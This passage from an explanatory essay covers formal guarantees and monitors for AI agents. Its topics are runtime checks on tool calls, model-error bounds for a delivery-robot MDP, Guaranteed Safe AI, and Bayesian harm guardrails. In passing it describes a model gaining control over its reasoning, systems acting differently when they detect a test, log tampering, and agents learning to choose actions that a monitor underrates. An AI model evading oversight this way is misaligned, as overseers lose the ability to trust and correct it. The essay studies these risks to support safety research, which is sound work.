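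Outsiders may have less evidence about Astra's reasoning than OpenAI does. AISI found that the summaries of reasoning available to users were missing from up to 80% of some long runs. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts objected to Astra's looped architecture, which reuses the same layers. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause.

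### Replaying a single decision

A stronger test for a single run is to repeat the decision with a different prompt but the same random numbers. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses a structural causal model to examine what an agent's final report would have been if the user had written a different prompt. The model's four variables are the user's prompt, the agent's action, the environment's response, and the final report.

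When the delivery robot gets stuck on a street, nobody can observe the random input that decided the outcome, but a language model's random numbers come from a program, so the operator can record them. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the short route if the number is no higher than that route's probability, which is 0.8 with the manager's note and 0.5 without it. If the recorded number was 0.6, the robot took the short route because of the note, in the sense that it would have taken the long route if the note had been absent. If the number was 0.3, the robot would have taken the short route with or without the note.

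An operator who has committed to the model and the seed could prove the results of the runs with and without the note. This would give an outsider a guarantee about this one action, instead of a rate over many actions. The guarantee would cover the effect of removing this note under this method of drawing random numbers. It wouldn't show that the written reasoning was faithful, although it could expose an explanation that left out a decisive note.

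Longer texts are harder to replay. Each random number affects the choice of one token, and a token can mean something different after the prompt changes. If the new prompt calls the short route "route A", a random number that favoured the word "short" no longer favours the same action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that such replays can fail to preserve the meaning of an action. If the replay produces a different action, the investigator also has to model how the environment would have responded.

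### Checking the action instead of the reason

A safety rule can apply to an agent's actions without relying on what the agent writes about them. Language-model agents usually act by calling tools, such as a program that sends an email or opens a door. A monitor can check each proposed call against formal rules before it runs and block any call that breaks them, much as a shield does for an MDP.

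*VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision of this kind into one query to a logic solver. Suppose a rule forbids the robot from entering a corridor after a spill until someone reports that the floor is clean. The log contains a spill report, a battery reading and a request to enter. The solver finds that the rule and the log conflict and returns a set of facts that is enough to produce the conflict: the spill report, the request, and the lack of a later cleaning report. These facts, which don't include the battery reading, are a sufficient explanation of why the monitor blocked the robot.

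Some systems also verify the agent's plan in advance. In *Soteria* (2026), a program checks the plan against the rules and against contracts that describe what each tool does. The agent may later depart from the plan, so a monitor checks every call again. If a tool's result breaks its contract, the monitor stops the run, because the earlier verification relied on that contract.

The rules can contain mistakes. *Tether* (2026) addresses this with Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle. A user states what the rules should guarantee, for example that secret data never reaches the agent, and a language model tries to write a proof that this holds for logs of any length. Lean checks the proof, so the user does not have to trust the language model. The rules in the paper's experiments had 24 parts, 7 of which protected secrets.

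*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends such checks to several agents that pass information to each other, using rules that can track data through any number of steps. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) splits each written rule into three parts and monitors each part separately. In simulations of casualty evacuation, military supply and a civilian task, the three monitors together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms. When only one or two were used, a substantial share of attacks got through. The checks took microseconds per event.

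Checks on an agent's actions have had mixed results on ordinary tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple checks can raise an agent's success rate by blocking actions that would silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible to complete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it tested on the tau2-bench benchmark.

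All these monitors depend on the log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests formal monitors on recorded attacks and concludes that their value depends as much on what the log records as on what the rules can express. If the log records that an agent sent a file but not where the contents came from, a monitor can't determine whether the agent broke a rule against sending out secrets.

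## What remains of a guarantee when the model is wrong?

A guarantee holds only within its model, even with a complete log and a valid proof. The certificate for the short route uses an estimated 0.1 probability of getting stuck, which the checker takes from the model. The model may be wrong in such estimates, in its choice of variables or in its rewards, and more data of the same kind does not correct all of these errors.

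### Wrong probabilities

If the robot gets stuck with probability $p$ and then calls for help, the short route is worth

$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p.$$

This exceeds the long route's 6 when $p$ is below about 0.133. The proof's conclusion that the short route is best still holds if the real risk is lower than 0.1, but not if it is more than about 0.033 higher. If the operator knows only that $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15, as in the first section's interval MDP, no proof can establish which route is better.

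Data can narrow the range. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the rate observed over $n$ independent trips lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an observed rate of 0.10, the margin has to be below 0.033 to exclude a reversal. With 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), that takes about 1,660 trips. The inequality has to hold even for a risk near 0.5, where outcomes vary most, so it demands more data than rare events usually need. The common approximation based on the normal distribution would need only about 310 trips, but its 95% is not exact. The number also rises steeply near the threshold. For an observed rate of 0.12, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 10,400 trips.

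Large models have many estimated probabilities. If a model has 1,000 of them, each with a 95% interval, up to 50 intervals on average will miss the true value. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 intervals are right, each probability needs about 4,770 trials instead of 1,660 to reach the same margin of error.

### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the real world. Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$, and with rewards between 0 and 1. For each state and action, let the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the next-state probabilities by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total, adding up the absolute differences (the L1 distance). Then for every policy and every starting state,

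$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To derive this, write the value in each MDP as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and subtract one equation from the other:

$$V - \hat V = (R - \hat R) + \gamma\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\,V + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P\,(V-\hat V).$$

The first term is at most $\epsilon_R$. In the second term, the differences $P - \hat P$ add up to zero, so the sum is at most half the L1 distance times the gap between the highest and lowest values of $V$. This gap can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning 1 at every step forever. The third term is at most $\gamma$ times the largest value error, $D$. Together these give

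$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma. The rule for the second term also works for the robot. Raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 changes two probabilities by 0.1 each, an L1 distance of 0.2. Half of this times the 30 between a delivery and a call for help is 3, and the short route's value does fall by 3, from 7 to 4.

With a discount factor of 0.99, exact rewards and an L1 transition error of 0.01, the bound is 49.5, although no policy can earn more than 100. An error of 0.01 in the rewards would add only 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the transition error is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon. That horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 here. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma for rewards up to $R_{\max}$, which makes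 the transition term $R_{\max}$ times larger.

The lemma overstates the danger. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that its recursion adds the full transition error again at every step, until more than all of the probability is in the wrong place. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap, which leads to the bound

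$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

For the same numbers, the bound is about 33.1. No smaller bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In one MDP, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 100. In the other, the agent has a 0.005 chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it cannot leave, which reduces the total to about 66.9.

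The errors may also lead an agent to choose the wrong policy. Its model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses, so the loss can be up to twice the value error, or about 66 out of 100. This bound is too wide to be informative about most decisions. The actual loss is often much smaller, because the worst case requires every error to push the agent towards the worst state.

### Planning for the worst case

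Robust value iteration can give a tighter guarantee because it uses the rewards and intervals of a particular model. For each action in an interval MDP, it finds the lowest expected value that the intervals allow. It does this by giving every possible next state its minimum probability, then assigning the remaining probability to the lowest-value states first, up to each state's maximum.

Suppose the short route can also lead to a late delivery, with a reward of 4. The probability of delivering on time is between 0.8 and 0.95, of delivering late between 0 and 0.1, and of getting stuck between 0.05 and 0.15. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.85. Of the remaining 0.15, the program gives 0.10 to getting stuck, which reaches its maximum, and 0.05 to the late delivery. The worst-case value is

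$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 20 = 5.2.$$

For each state, the program picks the action with the highest worst-case value, assigns that value to the state, and repeats until the values converge. In every MDP within the intervals, the resulting policy earns at least the calculated amount on average. Lally and colleagues run a version of this procedure on the interval MDP built from their counterfactual bounds.

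This guarantee can make the robot perform worse. In the original example, with a risk between 0.05 and 0.15, the robust choice is the long route. Compared with the short route, it gains 0.5 per trip if the risk is 0.15 but loses 2.5 if the risk is 0.05. An operator who wanted to keep the largest possible loss small would choose the short route. A robot that always takes the long route also collects no data about the short one, so the interval never narrows.

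The method also assumes that errors in different states are independent, so the worst case can occur everywhere at once. Suppose the short route has two stretches, and a lorry always blocks part of one of them. The robot gets stuck with probability 0.10 on the stretch with the lorry and 0.02 on the other. Wherever the lorry is, the risk for the whole route is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.98$, or about 0.118, so the short route is worth about 6.5 and is the better choice. An interval MDP contains only the range from 0.02 to 0.10 for each stretch. Robust value iteration therefore uses 0.10 for both, as if each had a lorry, which raises the risk to 0.19 and lowers the worst-case value to 4.3. The robot then takes the long route, even though the lorry can't be on both stretches at once. The guarantee is still true, because the intervals include the real situation, but it is weaker than it could be.

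### Certificates for a policy that is still learning

A learning agent has to try uncertain actions, and some attempts will go badly. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, propose that the learning algorithm report before each episode how bad its current policy might be. An episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy and $\rho^*$ the highest that any policy can achieve. Before episode $k$, the algorithm outputs its policy $\pi_k$, an interval $\mathcal{I}_k$ and a number $\epsilon_k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following must hold in all episodes:

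$$\rho(\pi_k) \in \mathcal{I}_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho^* - \rho(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k.$$

An algorithm could satisfy this by always reporting the largest possible shortfall, $H$. Dann and colleagues therefore also limit either the sum of the $\epsilon_k$ or the number of episodes in which $\epsilon_k$ exceeds a threshold. Earlier guarantees for learning algorithms limited the total shortfall or the number of bad episodes but didn't identify which episodes might be bad.

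For a finite MDP, the algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its records. It uses these estimates to calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each action, with a margin that shrinks with more observations. It then takes the action with the highest optimistic value. The best policy can't earn more than the optimistic value at the start of the episode, and the chosen policy can't earn less than the pessimistic one, so $\epsilon_k$ is the difference between the two.

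A simplified version shows how this works for the delivery robot. After the robot has got stuck on 40 of 400 trips by the short route, Hoeffding's inequality puts the risk of getting stuck between about 0.03 and 0.17. The short route's expected reward is then between about 5.0 and 9.0. The algorithm chooses the short route because 9.0 is more than the long route's expected reward of 6, and it reports a possible shortfall of about 4.1. An operator who can't accept an expected reward of 5.0 can send the robot by the long route that day. The reported shortfall is larger than necessary, because the short route's expected reward is at most about 1 below the long route's.

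With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes in which the certificate exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$\Big(\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon}\Big)\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

leaving out further logarithmic factors. Halving a small $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many episodes. For sufficiently small $\epsilon$, no algorithm can do better, apart from those factors. Calculating the pessimistic values also helps the algorithm learn faster, because they allow narrower margins for the optimistic ones.

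A second algorithm handles episodes that differ in observable ways, such as patients with different medical histories. It assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on this context. In a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps per episode, Dann and colleagues changed the mix of contexts after two million episodes. The policy's real shortfall and the certificates both rose sharply. Their correlation over the whole experiment was 0.94, although the algorithm was not given the real shortfall.

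In that experiment, unfamiliar contexts became more common, but the effect of each context stayed the same. If the effects had changed, the algorithm would have kept combining old and new records, and its certificates could have been wrong without warning. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm observes the state and every relevant part of the context. It covers only the expected reward, so a single episode may still be much worse than the certificate suggests.

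### A missing variable

Suppose the floor on the short route is wet one day in six, and the model has no variable for this.

| Floor | Share of days | Risk of getting stuck | Value of the short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 1/6 | 0.5 | −5 | Long |
| Dry | 5/6 | 0.02 | 9.4 | Short |
| All days together | 1 | 0.10 | 7 | Short |

The average risk is still exactly 0.10. As more data comes in, the interval around 0.10 shrinks and the proof that the short route is best looks more secure. But on a wet day, the robot loses 11 by not taking the long route. The interval can't show this loss because 0.10 is the correct average over all days.

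Part of the guarantee still holds, because the short route is better if the robot has to use the same route every day, with an average of 7 against 6. A robot that can see the floor and choose its route accordingly earns about 8.8. Someone who asks why the robot took the short route on a particular wet day is probably asking about that day, when the certified claim is false.

The simulation lemma allows for such an error only if the analyst enters its real size. On a wet day, the probabilities of delivering and getting stuck are each off by 0.4, so the L1 distance is 0.8. An analyst who calculates the likely error from the number of trips would enter a much smaller figure.

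The records may contain other signs of the missing variable. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day, the floor stays the same all day, and the robot gets stuck on both trips on 4.2% of days. If the risk were 0.10 on every trip, that would happen on only 1% of days. After the robot gets stuck once, the floor is probably wet, and the risk on the next trip that day is 0.42. The short route is then worth −2.6, so the robot should switch to the long one. Testing whether failures cluster can reveal an error that can't be seen in the average risk. Clustering also means that the 1,660 trips may not be enough, since Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trips.

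### Wrong rewards and changing conditions

A designer can also enter a wrong reward, such as −10 instead of −100 for a failed attempt to force a way through. In the model, forcing a way through is then worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$, which is better than calling for help, and the short route appears to be worth 9. A checker would confirm that this policy is optimal, but with the correct reward, the short route is worth only 4.5. The wrong number had no effect as long as the robot called for help. Optimization made the robot force its way through instead, because a program that searches for the highest value tends to choose actions with overstated rewards.

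Even a correctly typed reward may measure the wrong thing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, the number of parcels scanned at the door may track good service until a policy maximizes it. Learning the reward from people's choices is ambiguous in the same way as inferring goals from behaviour. The paper notes that, for most sources of data, even unlimited data would not remove this ambiguity.

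A correct model can also go out of date. In a rainy season, when floors are wet on half the days, the robot's average risk rises from 0.10 to 0.26 and the short route is worth only 2.2. Sometimes the policy causes the change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely in tests. If human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the test result no longer applies.

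Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the model's predictions fail, but detecting a failure can take many trips. Suppose trips are independent and the robot's operator raises an alarm if the robot gets stuck at least 17 times in 100 trips. If the risk of getting stuck is still 0.10 per trip, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If the risk has doubled, the operator will miss the change about one time in five. Even when the alarm works, the robot will have lost an average of 200 over those 100 trips, compared with taking the long route. That may be acceptable when the only harm is late parcels, but a monitor that needs many failures to detect a problem is little use when a single failure is a catastrophe.

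### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that builds AI systems around explicit models and includes the models' uncertainty in the proof. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof can cover a system that nobody understands, because the verifier may check the system's outputs one at a time before they take effect.

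Each component can be more or less rigorous. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect, through causal models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from human judges' impressions to a complete formal account of what people want. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count a system as guaranteed safe only if it uses the more rigorous versions. They argue that tests alone can't rule out failures in untested situations, and that a system might behave differently when it detects a test.

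"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives three responses to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow a pedestrian a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then check the specification against all of them. This is the same idea as an interval MDP. Second, if an AI system can reliably carry out plans complex enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible.

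The second response doesn't quite establish what the proof needs, because a system may be able to act effectively with a model that people can't read or check, and such a model wouldn't support an auditable guarantee. The last response is stronger. When the assumptions are written down, an inspector can see that the robot's model has no variable for the floor and ask about it, although the assumptions may still be false.

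A simple calculation shows how model uncertainty weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps will do so in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is about 0.90 after 100 steps but only 0.37 after 1,000. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short periods of operation, after which the system needs a new proof or must switch to a safe mode. Someone still has to estimate $\epsilon$, and an estimate based only on the robot's average risk would not account for the wet floor.

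### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that formal proofs work for software because software has complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, a verifier would need detailed data about the initial state of the world. He mentions the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered only the internal logic of its software, not the landing or a short circuit in the computer.

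*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees apply only to a model but argues that the model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whenever the temperature stays below 50, which may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Such a model does not need complete data about the initial state. Dickson also claims that advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal requires a quantified failure rate, which need not be zero.

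One example in the essay shows how far practice is from this ideal. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, even though the simulator had no certified limit on its error. This shows that a simplified model can be useful, but a guarantee requires more than usefulness.

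A sound model can also be useless. For the delivery robot, "the risk is between 0 and 1" is always true, but it only shows that the short route is worth between −20 and 10. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that sound models of complex situations can avoid this problem. The commenter also argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but this seems mistaken because the proof depends on the model being right, and a monitor can check whether it still is. Another participant agrees that much of the proposal is in its infancy but expects AI to help produce secure, verified software.

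The harder cases involve human psychology. In another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could build a sound model of it, or specify that a system must not exploit it. Designers can make a robot safe around pedestrians by assuming that they may move in any direction up to some maximum speed, but there is no obvious equivalent limit on what a person might believe or do after reading a message. If the model allows every reaction, no message is provably safe, and if it excludes some, the guarantee depends on a psychological theory.

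In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, saying that some proposals would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to develop verified software but does not see this as a substitute for work on AI safety. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One of Young's results is that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Like the earlier complexity results, this one concerns the worst case, so particular systems may still be easy to verify.

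### Bounds on harm across many theories

Instead of relying on one world model, a program can keep a list of theories and update its confidence in each as data arrive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use such a list to limit the probability that an action causes harm. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$. After the data $D$, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to those data:

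$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau).$$

Averaging the theories' predictions of harm can be dangerous, because the true theory may be in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic prediction is safe but would usually block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior eventually settles on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't apply to an agent whose own learning changes what it observes.

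Their second result covers such agents. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. The program ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps those whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for themselves and all higher-ranked theories. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all times and for every action under consideration:

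$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, D).$$

The proof uses the same principle as the supermartingale certificates. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability is never expected to rise. The chance that this inverse ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$. If it never does, the posterior probability of the true theory stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$, so the program never drops the true theory.

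Suppose the harm is a robot getting stuck, and three theories with equal priors assign this a probability of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 per trip. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.017. After 20 trips on which the robot got stuck twice, the theories' posterior probabilities are about 0.16, 0.84 and 0.0005. The program drops the last theory and reports a risk of at most 0.10. On a wet day this bound is wrong, because none of the three theories describes the wet floor correctly.

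We can add a fourth theory that puts the risk at 0.5 on wet days and 0.02 on dry days, and give all four theories equal priors. We also assume that the robot makes one trip a day and can see whether the floor is wet today, but that the old records omit this information. The new theory fits the records exactly as well as a constant risk of 0.10, so the program keeps both. On a wet day, the bound rises to 0.5. The method can therefore protect the robot from a variable missing from its data, but only if someone has thought of a theory that includes it.

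Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds. The agent has to learn which actions bring high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. The rewards depend on unknown numbers with 1,024 possible settings. A guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above a threshold. The researchers played 10,000 games for each version.

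With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With a large $\alpha$, explosions were common, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions. If each of the 1,024 settings counts as a separate theory, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. At that level the guardrail blocks almost everything, so the more permissive versions had little or no guarantee.

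With a threshold of 0.1, the agent wasn't safe even with perfect knowledge of each action's risk. As with shields, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. An agent that takes a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

The method also has to learn what harm is. Suppose one theory predicts when the robot gets stuck, and another predicts when the log records that it got stuck. They agree as long as the log is accurate. If the robot gets stuck and the log fails, the new data favour the theory about the log, even though the other theory describes the actual harm. With a small enough $\alpha$, the program will probably keep both theories until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

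Bengio and colleagues describe several problems to solve before such a guardrail could be practical. A realistic list of theories is too large to search exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate the posterior probabilities and find the cautious theories. The proofs don't cover that network's errors. An agent trained to get its actions approved might learn to choose actions whose risk the network underestimates.
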